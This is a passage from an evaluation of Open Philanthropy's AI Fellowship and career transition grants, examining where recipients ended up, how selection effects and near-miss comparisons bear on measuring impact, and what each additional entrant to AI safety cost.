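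Including the three missing members of the 2019 class might raise these figures. Smitha Milli was the only fellow in the first two classes whose profile met the strict rule. Pratyusha Kalluri and Siddharth Karamcheti both mentioned interpretability or safety. If all three kept these interests, the broad total for the first two classes would be nine of 15, or 60%, and the strict total would be one.

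Later classes probably produced more alignment researchers. At least two of the ten fellows from 2020 became alignment researchers, as did at least one each from 2021 and 2022, compared with none or perhaps one of the seven from 2018. But the later fellows also started closer to the subject. Six of the 11 profiles from 2022 met the strict rule at selection, so about half of that class would count as successes under the strict definition even if every fellow just continued the research they had described.

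The four well-known alignment researchers fit this pattern, as none of them seems to have first become interested in alignment during the fellowship. Hendrycks and Burns had both written about human values before becoming fellows, and Gleave was already an experienced safety researcher. Perez's profile met neither the strict nor the wider rule, but he was already working on a closely related problem.

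Comparisons between classes are also unfair to the most recent one. The 2018 fellows have had eight years to develop, while a student who began a five-year PhD in autumn 2022 will finish in 2027 and has had little chance to found an organization or lead a research group. But many of the 2018 fellows looked for work when alignment research had far fewer jobs, so some may have stayed in general machine learning for lack of an alternative.

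### How famous names change the picture

Supporters of the program could cite Hendrycks and Gleave, who each co-founded a safety organization, while critics could cite Brown and Gomez, who helped build more powerful AI. Each pair is two of the 41 fellows, or 5%. The next table gives the results with and without these four people.

| Fellows counted | Strict definition | Broad definition | General machine learning |
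|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 from the first two classes | 0 of 12 (0%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| The same 12 without Brown and Gomez | 0 of 10 (0%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| The 12 plus Hendrycks, Perez, Burns and Gleave | 4 of 16 (25%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Those 16 without Hendrycks and Gleave | 2 of 14 (14%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Adding four famous people raises the strict success rate from 0 to 25%, and removing two of them nearly halves it. The broad rate is steadier because it includes more researchers who are less famous. The four were included because they succeeded, so the 25% is not an estimate for the whole program. Of all 41 fellows, at least four (10%) went on to work mainly on alignment or AI safety, and at least ten (24%) did either that or related work. The true figures could be far higher, because most members of the later classes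 have not been coded.

Counting fellows also gives every success equal weight, which Open Philanthropy never did. As an invented example, if two fellows each contributed 50 units of value and the other 39 contributed one unit each, the total would be 139. Removing the top two would reduce the total value by 72% but the number of fellows by only 5%.

Such a result would be consistent with hits-based giving, but most of the apparent value would disappear if those two people would have done the same work without a fellowship. Harm can be just as concentrated. If Brown's work on reasoning models turned out to have sped up AI development dangerously, that one career could matter more than several modest contributions to robustness, to the extent that the fellowship had contributed to it.

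## What recipients of transition grants went on to do

Recipients of Open Philanthropy's transition grants are much harder to track than its AI fellows, all of whose names it announced. Coefficient Giving publishes career information for only four recipients. None of them worked on AI safety when they first received a grant, but all four do now.

### Four published careers

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft, working on cloud automation, when a BlueDot course convinced her that AI safety was urgent. Her grant let her quit and paid for a summer of preparation and a master's degree in machine learning at University College London.

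Coefficient Giving says the grant was meant to support a move from software engineering to AI safety research, and Souly made that move. As a student, she studied how AI agents cooperate. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where she started on value learning and switched to the safety of language models. There she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse.

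Souly next joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. There she has helped test models before their release and has studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. She now does alignment research, looking for signs that frontier models are misaligned. She was still at the institute in September 2026, when *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* listed her as a mentor for MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers.

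Bryce Cai's career differed most from what he had planned. He studied chemistry and mathematics, and in 2021 he co-founded a startup that let biologists run tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, without programming. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career and chose technical AI safety research. His grant covered living expenses for a transition of three to six months and came with an invitation to spend a week at Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley.

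Cai planned to spend the time on introductory projects in subjects including interpretability and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it. He dropped the plan after SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, offered him an internship.

During the internship, Cai developed ABLE, a test of how well AI agents can use specialized biology software to design proteins. According to *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, nobody had studied this systematically, although the skill could help with useful research or with misuse. SecureBio then hired him full-time, and MATS's *Bryce Cai* listed him in September 2026 as a senior research engineer. He also co-authored *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced further tests of what AI agents can do in biology, including some on DNA design and laboratory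 automation.

Cai ended up in a job that uses both his biology and his programming, while the projects he originally proposed would have used little of the biology. It would therefore be a mistake to count him as a failure for not following his proposal. He estimates that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the grant.

Robi Rahman had spent three years "earning to give", which means taking a job in order to donate much of the income. He had trained as a chemical engineer and was finishing a master's degree in data science at Harvard when he received his grant. It paid for four months of part-time study and internships, far less than Souly's degree.

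Rahman's first project was an algorithm that identifies endangered animals for the conservation nonprofit WildTrack. It gave him practice in machine learning, though it had nothing to do with AI risk. He then worked part-time on the 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. From 2023 to 2025 he was a data scientist at Epoch AI, a research organization that follows trends in AI, where he helped build its databases of AI models and hardware.

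In August 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Robi Rahman* listed him as a senior data scientist. He is on the institute's governance team and still tracks what goes into building advanced AI. He moved into AI safety, as he had planned, but as a data specialist rather than an alignment researcher.

Cecil Abungu, the constitutional lawyer who received the earliest dated grant, followed his plan most closely. In his first year in AI governance, he read widely and presented his work at research seminars. His second grant, in late 2021, supports a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge, which he is doing while running the ILINA Program, an African initiative for research on AI governance. He says that without the second grant he would probably "have to do other kinds of work" to pay for the PhD.

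In August 2026, nearly five years after the second grant, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), where Abungu spent half of his first year in the field, still described him as a PhD student. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, his recent research covers legal liability for highly capable AI and the role of countries in the global south. His organization, ILINA, also receives money from Coefficient Giving. Because the same funder supports both his studies and ILINA, his staying in the field is weaker evidence of success than a job with a different funder would be.

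### Why four successes give no success rate

All four recipients meet the strict definition of success used for the AI fellows, while none of the 12 fellows examined in detail does. This does not show that transition grants work better, because Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to present. The fellowship would also have a perfect record if its funder had published only the careers of Hendrycks, Perez, Burns and Gleave.

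If the program has made 119 grants, one of the rough estimates given earlier, Coefficient Giving would have about 107 successes to choose from if 90% of recipients had moved into useful work, and about six if only 5% had. Either number is enough to supply the four published stories. The stories show that some recipients moved into useful work, but they are compatible with almost any success rate above a few percent.

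Even a random sample of four would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If all four had succeeded, the true rate could still be as low as 47%, because at that rate all four would succeed about one time in 20.

Factors other than the funder's choice probably also affect which recipients are profiled. A recipient who spent six months studying, found no job and went back to accounting is unlikely to want a profile on a foundation's website. Someone whose work is hard to explain, or who advises a government in confidence, may be left out for reasons unrelated to success. Leaving out people in this second group could make the program look worse than it is, but omissions like the first are probably much more common.

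### Public records and a staff estimate

Open Philanthropy's grants database does not identify the other recipients. It lists early-career funding as "Scholarship (Various)" and gives one total for each round. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on career transitions for people who had held grants from the FTX Future Fund. It again published only the total, although it listed many of the organizations it rescued on separate pages.

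Some recipients' names may once have been public. Open Philanthropy said that the recipients of its 2021 early-career funding had reviewed the grant page before publication. It also planned to update the page for a separate scholarship program, for careers in AI policy, once it knew "the full list of recipients". An evaluator could look for names in older versions of these pages, but would still need to find out what the recipients went on to do.

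Between November 2024 and April 2025, Open Philanthropy lowered its total for transition grants from 2022 to 2024 by about $35,000, to $6,725,013. This is the only hint in the totals of what happened to recipients, and it may mean that some stopped early, since those who do are supposed to return unused money. The foundation does adjust its published figures for refunds, and once did so for a $700 refund in the AI policy scholarships.

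Refunds might therefore explain the fall, but so might a correction or a canceled grant. Even if recipients did return money, the total doesn't show why. A person whose transition ends after four months returns money whether they found an excellent job in AI safety or gave up.

The only staff estimate of outcomes seems to be Putz's guess that most recipients find paid positions in less than a year. He did not say whether those positions were in the field, so he may have been counting people such as a software engineer who studies AI safety for six months and then returns to ordinary software engineering. The guess is much more encouraging if he meant jobs that reduce catastrophic risk.

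### Career changes that failed or took longer

People who tried to move into AI safety have also published their own accounts, three of which are below. There is no sign that any of the three people had a transition grant from Open Philanthropy, so their accounts show only what could have happened to the recipients whose careers the foundation has not reported on.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a failed attempt to move into AI policy. Its author studied philosophy at Oxford, worked as a software developer for about five years and then took a master's degree in Canada to make the switch. Several scholarships paid for the degree. The author wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for an AI crisis, completed a government internship and sent summaries of safety research to a senior official.

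*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a path that, up to graduation, looks a lot like Souly's, from software through a master's degree to a relevant internship. The writer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and for posts at organizations connected with a major international report on AI safety. People who seemed likely to know had said the writer sounded "super-qualified", but the writer didn't get a single interview and gave up a year after the internship.

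In the postmortem, the author gives two main explanations: Canada had few such jobs, and the author had little direct experience of policy. Neither is a lack of ability or commitment, so a funder could have judged this applicant correctly and the career change could still have failed. The author also tells readers not to rely on one story and to look for a survey with a meaningful sample size.

*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a less clear-cut outcome. The researcher switched from testing models to interpretability two weeks before the release of GPT-4 brought AI testing far more attention. Interpretability turned out to be a poor fit, but the researcher "was already funded to work on it" and used engineering skills to speed up a collaborator's project. The researcher finished little that year but ended it with a job offer from the UK government's AI task force,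 the predecessor of the institute where Souly works.

Cai's results in that first year would have disappointed an evaluator, although his next job would have counted as a success. The account also suggests that he was lucky, or his funder was wise, in that he could drop interpretability for something that suited him better.

The third account, *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, is by an urban planning consultant who was 57 in 2023, when concern about AI led him to look for a new career. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, networking, job applications and some contract work. He reports about 50 rejections before MATS made him its operations director in June 2025. He had family support, enough money and no deadline. He thought his core skills had barely improved during the search, but he had learned how the field worked and had met people who could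 give him references.

His search took about a year and a half, much longer than most transition grants last. If he had relied on a six-month grant, he might have had to stop long before he succeeded.

### How to measure a success rate

Coefficient Giving could calculate a success rate from four pieces of information:

- every grant it made in a fixed period, including those that recipients gave up early
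- a definition of relevant work, which it should write down before looking at anyone's career
- the share of recipients whom it managed to trace
- the share in relevant work one year and three years after their grants ended

The two dates matter because some people, like the urban planner, would fail the first check and pass the second, while others would find a job quickly but soon leave the field. Counting from the end of the grant also matters for degrees. If the clock started when the foundation awarded the money, a PhD student would count as working in the field after three years only because the foundation was still paying for the PhD.

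The definition has to cover more than alignment research. Otherwise it would count Souly but exclude the other three published recipients, even though their grants achieved the program's purpose. It would also help to report separately on people whose jobs depend on Coefficient Giving's money.

Some recipients will be impossible to find, and more of them as time passes. The table uses invented results for 100 grants.

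| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients traced | 80 | 65 |
| In relevant work | 48 | 39 |
| Share of those traced | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all 100, if none of the missing are in relevant work | 48% | 39% |
| Share of all 100, if all of the missing are | 68% | 74% |

A funder could truthfully report 60% both times, but by the third year the real figure could be between 39% and 74%. It would probably be nearer the bottom of that range, because people who leave AI safety are harder to find than those who stay, who tend to appear on the websites of a few dozen well-known organizations.

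Recipients must report changes in income or enrollment only during the grant. For someone with six months of funding, this requirement ends before the first follow-up would begin. The staff may well keep in touch with recipients afterwards, and they may have unpublished figures.

Coefficient Giving publishes estimates of the social return on its grants to organizations that help people change careers. In a funding round for career and effective giving organizations, it received 474 applications and awarded about $13 million to 28 of them through its main fund for that work. It put the average modeled social return on those grants at roughly 5,500x, but warned that the estimates were early and uncertain. A success rate for transition grants would need far less modeling, because the foundation knows whom it paid and would mainly have to ask them what they are doing now.

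## Estimating what a grant changed for its recipient

Even if Coefficient Giving traced every recipient of a transition grant, it would not know how many of them had moved into AI safety because of the money. Some would have done so anyway. The counterfactual effect of a grant on entry to the field leaves those people out:

**Counterfactual effect = chance of entering the field with the grant − chance of entering it without the grant**

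Suppose that some group of software engineers have a 65% chance of moving into AI safety if they get a grant and a 50% chance if they don't, so the effect of a grant is 15 percentage points. If a funder pays 100 of them, about 65 will enter the field, and about 15 of those will be there because of the grants. Nobody can say which 15, because nobody can observe what a recipient would have done without the grant. An evaluator has to estimate that, either from the careers of similar people or from what recipients think they would have done.

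A grant's effect can be negative. A student who would have left a PhD early for a job in AI safety might stay because of five years of secure funding, and drift into other research.

A grant can also do good without changing whether someone enters the field. Asya Bergal encouraged students who run university groups to apply for Open Philanthropy's money even if they would have done the work as volunteers, partly because she thinks people generally do better work when they are paid. If she is right, counting only the people whom grants bring into the field will miss part of the benefit.

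### Ways a grant could change a career

The same grant can matter a lot to one person and hardly at all to another, depending on what they would otherwise lack.

| What the grant provides | Student at a top machine learning department | Person leaving a job |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Usually a small effect, because other funding is often available | Often decisive for someone with few savings |
| Freedom | Can remove teaching duties or a supervisor's control over the topic | Little effect, since resigning already ends the old duties |
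| Time | Some, if the student would otherwise teach | Months of full-time study or job searching |
| Contacts | Meetings with other fellows | None by default, though some grants come with a visit to a research center |
| Prestige | A small addition to a strong CV | May reassure employers who don't know the applicant |
| Interest | Could draw in someone who had never considered alignment | Little effect, because the person has already decided |

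For a student at Stanford or Berkeley, the most likely benefits are freedom to choose a research topic, contacts, and interest in alignment. The freedom matters only for students who want to work on alignment but have supervisors who would stop them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of Stanford and Berkeley students have such supervisors, and a quarter of that group want to work on alignment. Freedom could then change the direction of at most 5% of students, or about two of the 41 AI fellows. If the program had a large effect on entry into alignment, most of that effect would have to come from contacts and interest.

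People leaving a job mainly need money and time. Without a grant, many would study in the evenings and apply for jobs while still employed, so a grant may speed up a move they would have made eventually.

Some of the AI Fellowship's influence may have come before Open Philanthropy paid anyone, because everyone who applied, including those who were rejected, had to think about AI's long-term effects. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants can't detect this influence.

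### How a program with no effect can look successful

Suppose 400 people apply for a fellowship that has no effect on anyone's career, and 20 of them would do notable alignment work without any help. The funder chooses ten fellows. The number of fellows who do notable work then depends entirely on which applicants the funder chooses.

| How the funder chooses | Fellows who do notable work | Share of fellows | Share of the 390 others |
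|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 400 | 0.5 on average | 5% | 5% |
| At random from a good shortlist | 4 on average | 40% | 4% |
| With perfect foresight | 10 | 100% | 3% |

In the second row, the staff use papers, references and interviews to draw up a shortlist of 40 that includes 16 of the 20 future alignment researchers. They can't tell which 16 these are, so they pick ten fellows at random from the shortlist. On average, four of the ten go on to do notable work, which makes the fellows about ten times as likely to do so as the other applicants. The funder could truthfully publish that figure, and many readers would take it as proof that the fellowship works.

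The other 30 people on the shortlist are near misses, who are worth studying because they give a much better comparison. On average, 12 of them are future alignment researchers, which is also 40%, so the apparent benefit disappears.

Even a funder with no skill could often cite a success. If it chose ten of the 400 at random, it would have a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 20.

Good selection also limits what a grant can achieve. A funder with perfect foresight would fill its class with people who were certain to do notable alignment work anyway, so a grant could not raise their chances. The fellowship could make a difference only to the 380 others. The four AI fellows best known for alignment research were all working on alignment or a closely related problem when Open Philanthropy chose them. Their success is good evidence that the foundation chose well, but it does little to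 show that the money mattered.

### Asking recipients what they would have done

The easiest method is to ask recipients what they would have done without the grant. Bryce Cai told Coefficient Giving that he would have moved into AI safety several months later. Taken literally, this means the grant added a few months of his work in the field but had almost no effect on whether he entered it. Cecil Abungu thought he would probably have had to take other work to pay for his PhD, which suggests he would have been slower or more distracted, but not necessarily that he would have given up the PhD.

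Both answers are modest, which makes them more believable than a claim that the grant changed everything. But recipients were talking to the organization that had funded them and might fund them again. They also don't know what would have happened without the grant. Someone who thinks they would have needed an extra four months might have run out of savings after two and gone back to their old job.

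A funder can check what applicants say they would do without a grant by asking all of them before it makes its decisions, then finding out what the rejected ones did. Suppose that 50 rejected applicants had said they would give up on AI safety without a grant, and 20 of them entered the field within two years anyway. The funder could then discount the same statement from recipients by about 40%. The correction is only approximate, since the funder did not reject those 50 at random, but it requires little more than a follow-up email.

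### Comparing recipients with near misses

A comparison with near misses relies on applicants' actual careers rather than on opinions about what the grant changed. The evaluator tracks applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff in the same way and compares how many in each group entered the field. If the two groups had similar prospects when they applied, the difference is a fair estimate of the grant's effect.

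Staff must first have recorded how they ranked applicants. Many funders have no exact cutoff, because a panel discusses the scores and then makes exceptions. An evaluator can still estimate where the cutoff fell and compare, say, the five funded applicants closest to it with the five closest rejected applicants in each round. This comparison can mislead if the panel had good reasons for its exceptions. If staff moved someone up because of a hunch about that person, the two groups differed somewhat before any grants were made.

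Coefficient Giving turns down some promising applicants for transition grants because they already have money. These people are likely to do well without a grant, so counting them as near misses would make the program look less useful than it was. To avoid this, the evaluator needs to know why the staff rejected each applicant as well as how the staff ranked them.

Rejected applicants may also find funding later. Bergal said that Open Philanthropy's staff had given separate grants to many applicants who fell below the bar for its Century Fellowship. Comparing those people with the fellows would show how much more a fellowship is worth than a smaller grant from the same foundation, but it would show little about the value of the foundation's money as a whole. The comparison would be fairer if an unrelated funder had funded those applicants instead, because the fellows could probably have gone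 to that funder too.

### Drawing lots among close candidates

With a lottery, the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the two groups were alike. If 100 people apply, the staff might fund the 20 they are sure about, reject the 40 they are sure they don't want, and draw lots for 20 more grants among the remaining 40. Any difference in prospects between the 20 winners and the 20 losers is then due to chance, and such differences average out over several rounds.

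A lottery sacrifices little if the staff cannot rank the applicants in the middle, but it measures the grant's effect only for those borderline applicants. The top applicants might gain less, because they have other offers, or more, because they can make better use of five free years.

A lottery would have suited the AI Fellowship, which filled a handful of places each year, better than it suits transition grants. Coefficient Giving intends to fund every transition grant applicant above its bar, so a lottery would require it to reject some people it thinks are worth funding or accept some it thinks fall slightly short. Either mistake would do little harm if the lottery included only applicants near the bar.

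The foundation does not appear to have published a near-miss comparison or run a lottery for either program.

### How little 41 fellows can reveal

Suppose Open Philanthropy found a perfect near miss for each of its 41 fellows, and that 30% of such people enter the field without a fellowship. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is:

**1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.20**

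The margin of error is 20 percentage points in either direction. If 45% of the fellows and 30% of the near misses entered the field, the true effect could be anywhere from about −5 to 35 points.

A ten-point effect would be large for a program of this kind, but this comparison would usually miss it. If the fellowship raised the chance of entry from 30% to 40%, a standard statistical test would find a clear benefit less than one time in five. The evaluator would need about 350 fellows and 350 near misses to have an 80% chance of finding it. At the average size of the five classes, Open Philanthropy would have taken more than 40 years to select that many fellows.

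Adding more rejected applicants helps only a little. With 410 of them instead of 41, the margin would fall from 20 points to about 15, and most of the 410 would have ranked too low to count as near misses.

The evaluator might do better to measure something more common or more gradual than entry, such as the number of alignment papers each person writes, although a few prolific people could dominate the averages. Transition grants are also more promising to study. If the program has made 250 grants, the highest of the rough estimates given earlier, the margin would be about eight points, compared with about 12 for 119 grants.

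### What science funders have found

Public science agencies handle thousands of applications and often keep reviewers' scores, so economists and sociologists have made these comparisons with much larger groups.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied for these National Institutes of Health grants between 1980 and 2000. Applicants with better scores tend to do better whether or not they are funded, so they used regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in later success at the funding cutoff that the gradual rise in applicant quality can't explain. They found that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. An ordinary regression gave a similar estimate, so the selection of stronger applicants does not seem to have distorted it much in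 this case.

Larger grants to more advanced scientists produced less per dollar. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that roughly $1.7 million in standard NIH research grants over the same years also led to only one additional publication, plausibly because scientists with their own laboratories can look for money elsewhere when they miss a grant. If so, funders should expect to change less when they support people with good alternatives, which counts against the AI Fellowship more than against transition grants. But these studies measured extra papers by people who were already researchers, which is a different result from bringing someone into a new field.

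*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) came closer to measuring careers. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to lead to more success. The paper uses records from the main Dutch program for young scientists, which offers recent PhDs €250,000 grants and funds applicants strictly by rank. The table compares the two ranks just above the cutoff with the two just below it.

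| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10–16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the winners had also received about €180,000 more in other grants, on average. The early grant made them more successful, but it had no measurable effect on their publications or citations, which showed no jump at the cutoff.

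Part of the gap arose because near misses applied for mid-career grants less often than winners did. Bol and colleagues found that this wasn't because more of them had left academia or moved abroad. A quarter of the near misses who applied for a mid-career grant won one. If near misses had applied as often as winners and kept the same success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. The remaining 11 points of the gap come from the winners' higher success rate when they applied. Their first grant may have impressed the reviewers, or it may have given them time to write better proposals.

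An evaluator of the AI Fellowship should be careful about treating professorships and later awards as evidence of its impact. Several fellows have become professors and at least two won fellowships from AI2050. Having the AI Fellowship on their CVs may have helped with both, but it could have done so without adding anything to alignment research.

More recent data suggest that the Dutch result is unusually large. Across 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America, 26% of people who had won early-career funding won later funding from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. After rounding, the benefit of an early grant was about three percentage points, with a roughly 9% probability that there was no benefit. Most of the 11-point gap was apparently a selection effect. In these programs, winners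 did better later mainly because they applied more often, and reviewers did not clearly favor them. In the Dutch program, more frequent applications explained only part of the gap.

Comparing AI fellows with all rejected applicants could produce an error of the same size. A three-point effect would also be far too small to detect among 41 fellows.

### What rejection does to people

A near-miss comparison captures both the help that winners receive and any harm that rejection does to the others. If the Dutch near misses gave up on later grants partly because rejection discouraged them, the winners' advantage overstates how much the grants helped the winners. Closing the program would deprive future winners of the money, but it would also spare future applicants that discouragement.

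The AI Fellowship rejected well over 1,000 people. If only one in 100 of them lost interest in alignment as a result, the field lost more than ten possible entrants, which could easily cancel out the program's effect on its 41 fellows. Nobody knows whether this happened, and applying might just as well have made rejected students more interested. Bol and colleagues propose an inexpensive remedy: telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

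Data from the NIH provide some evidence that rejection makes good people better. Of the junior scientists who applied for its standard research grants between 1990 and 2005, 561 narrowly won and 623 narrowly missed. Near misses were about 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear from the NIH's system for good over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by near misses who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

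The gap among the NIH applicants could easily be a selection effect. Suppose 40 fellows and 40 near misses each include ten outstanding researchers, and rejection drives 20 of the ordinary near misses out of the field. Outstanding researchers then make up 25% of the fellows but 50% of the remaining near misses, even though rejection made nobody a better researcher. The NIH gap remained after an attempt to correct for this by excluding the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people.

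The data from the 14 programs suggest that the correction was not enough. Near misses who applied again had more highly cited work than winners who applied again, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they reapplied. Evaluators of the AI Fellowship would have the same problem if they compared only the people who ended up in alignment and excluded those who left the field or never entered it.

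### Training that changes what people do

Most of these studies concern people who had already chosen their field. A medical program is closer to the hoped-for case of a machine learning student discovering alignment. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019) summarizes a study by Pierre Azoulay, one of the economists behind the HHMI study, with Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness. They followed young doctors who took part in the NIH's Associate Training Program, an intensive introduction to research. These doctors went into research, published and won grants at higher rates than similar doctors who had not taken part.

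So early exposure can probably change the kind of work people do, though the doctors who joined the program may have been keener on research than others whose records looked similar. The program also gave them much more than money, whereas Open Philanthropy's AI fellows spent nearly all their time in the same departments as before. Transition grants vary more. One that pays for an internship at a safety organization resembles the doctors' training more than one that pays for six months of study at home does.

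Researchers have studied grants for graduate students less than grants for professors and postdocs. A student who can leave a supervisor's project might start working on alignment, but might also lose close guidance. Results for professors and postdocs don't show which outcome is more common among students.

### The cost of one additional entrant

With an estimate of the counterfactual effect, a funder can work out what it pays for each person who enters the field because of its grants:

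**Cost per additional entrant = cost per recipient ÷ counterfactual effect**

Open Philanthropy's figures work out to roughly $210,000 per AI fellow. The table compares this with a $30,000 transition grant, the amount in Open Philanthropy's example of funding six months of study. The table leaves out staff time, and its three effects are assumptions.

| Assumed effect | AI Fellowship ($210,000) | Transition grant ($30,000) |
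|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $10.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 percentage points | $2.1 million | $300,000 |
| 30 percentage points | $700,000 | $100,000 |

If both grants raise a recipient's chance of entry by the same amount, the fellowship costs seven times as much per additional entrant. To match the cost per additional entrant of a transition grant that raises this chance by ten percentage points, the fellowship would have to raise it by 70 points, which is hardly possible for students who were free to study whatever they liked.

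The fellowship compares better with transition grants if its entrants are more likely to contribute to the field. In the earlier invented example, a strong machine learning student who entered the field had a 40% chance of contributing, and a career changer had an 8% chance. If both grants raise the recipient's chance of entering the field by ten percentage points, an additional contributor costs $5.25 million through the fellowship and $3.75 million through transition grants. The fellowship would then be better value if the average fellow's contribution were worth more than 1.4 times the average career changer's.

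Grants that mostly save time are better measured by cost per additional year of work than by cost per additional entrant. If a $30,000 grant brings someone into the field four months early and changes nothing else, the cost per additional entrant is infinite because the person would have entered anyway, but the funder is paying $90,000 per additional year of work. That is about the cost of employing someone, and it may be well worth it for a good researcher.

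The AI Fellowship's cost per additional entrant to the field could fall anywhere in a wide range. If Open Philanthropy compared its 41 fellows with 41 applicants who narrowly missed selection, it might find that the fellows were ten percentage points more likely to enter the field. With a margin of error of 20 points, the true effect could be as high as 30 points, or $700,000 per additional entrant. It could also be zero or negative, in which case the foundation spent over $8 million on fellowships without adding anyone to the field.

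## Whether the programs shaped who entered the field

AI safety had perhaps a hundred technical researchers in 2018 and about 600 by 2025. A supporter of Open Philanthropy's two programs might claim that the programs added people to the field, changed what kind of people entered it, or helped recipients bring in others.

To show that the programs added people to the field, an evaluator has to know how many recipients entered because of their grants, and whether they took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. Comparing recipients' backgrounds with those of people who came by other routes would show whether the programs changed the kind of people who entered. Measuring recipients' effects on others requires a record of the students they taught and the organizations they started, and some idea of where those students and staff would otherwise be.

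### How many people the programs could have added

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best estimates of the field's size over time. It counts full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The total was about 400 in 2022, with 300 in technical work and 100 in governance, advocacy and similar work. By 2025 it was about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in the other areas.

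The author gives no separate total for 2018 but lists when each organization began. Thirteen of the technical ones existed by 2018. If they had already reached the sizes listed in 2025, they would have employed 134 people then. That is surely too high, since it assumes DeepMind had 30 safety researchers from the start. In an earlier version, the author assumed each organization began with one person and grew steadily, which would give about 53 people for 2018.

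| Year | Technical AI safety | AI fellows chosen so far | Fellows as a share of the technical field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53 to 134 | 7 | 5% to 13% |
| 2022 | 300 | 41 | 14% |
| 2025 | 600 | 41 | 7% |

The last column shows the most the AI Fellowship could have contributed, and the actual contribution was much smaller. Most fellows were not working on safety when Open Philanthropy chose them. Only four are known to have gone on to work mainly on alignment or AI safety, equal to 1.3% of the technical field in 2022. If the fellowship raised each fellow's chance of entering the field by ten percentage points, it added about four people.

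Transition grants could have added more people. The rough estimates given earlier are 50 to 250 grants from 2022 to 2025, when the field grew by about 700 people. If there were 119 grants, two thirds of them were for AI safety, and each of those raised the recipient's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, they would have added about 12 people, or 1.7% of the growth. Even a much more generous guess, with 250 grants all for AI safety and an effect of 30 points, gives only 75 people, or 11%.

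The field estimates are shaky. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organization. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. But the 2025 list gives the Washington think tank CSET 20 safety-focused researchers, while a commenter on the 2022 version, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, had heard that it had well under ten.

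The people in the two counts also don't fully match. The 2025 analysis lists more than a dozen university groups but leaves out Aditi Raghunathan's at Carnegie Mellon, even though Open Philanthropy has funded it. Some fellows who do relevant work are therefore missing from the total that the table compares them with.

A grant can also change a recipient's career without enlarging the field. If a transition grant helps an engineer get the only vacancy at a safety organization, another applicant loses the job. Unless that applicant finds other work in the field, the field gains only the difference between what the two would have contributed. The estimates of 12 and 75 don't adjust for this, so they are probably too high for any period when there were fewer jobs than good applicants.

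Both programs also had small budgets. The whole AI Fellowship cost about as much as donors gave to AI safety in 2017 alone, which was around $9 million according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. By 2025, Coefficient Giving alone was giving over $400 million a year. Good Ventures' latest total for transition grants, $7.5 million over more than three years, is less than 2% of that. Programs this small could have been worth their cost even if they contributed only a little to the field's growth.

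### What Open Philanthropy's surveys found

Open Philanthropy also surveyed people about what had led them into work it considered a priority for the long-term future. The survey ran from September to November 2020 and covered people who were doing such work or were interested in it. Staff asked advisors in technical AI safety, biosecurity and other fields to recommend people with very promising careers. As a guideline, advisors should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to prevent the person they recommended from being blocked from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, according to a description of the method on the EA Forum. Respondents received $200 each for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

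Respondents first named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, without choosing from a list. About half of the 867 answers concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, or related ideas and communities. Other answers included a supportive family and a naturally open mind. Later in the questionnaire, respondents rated 34 organizations, books, blogs and meeting places that the staff had picked.

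Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the foundation's grantmaking in this area. The influences that did best on several measures, as Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports, were:

- the career advice organization 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford
- the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer

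This list includes no scholarship programs, but the survey came too early to measure the effects of the AI Fellowship or the transition grants. Rose thought most of the effects it recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018. The first fellows were chosen in 2018, and early-career funding began in the year of the survey.

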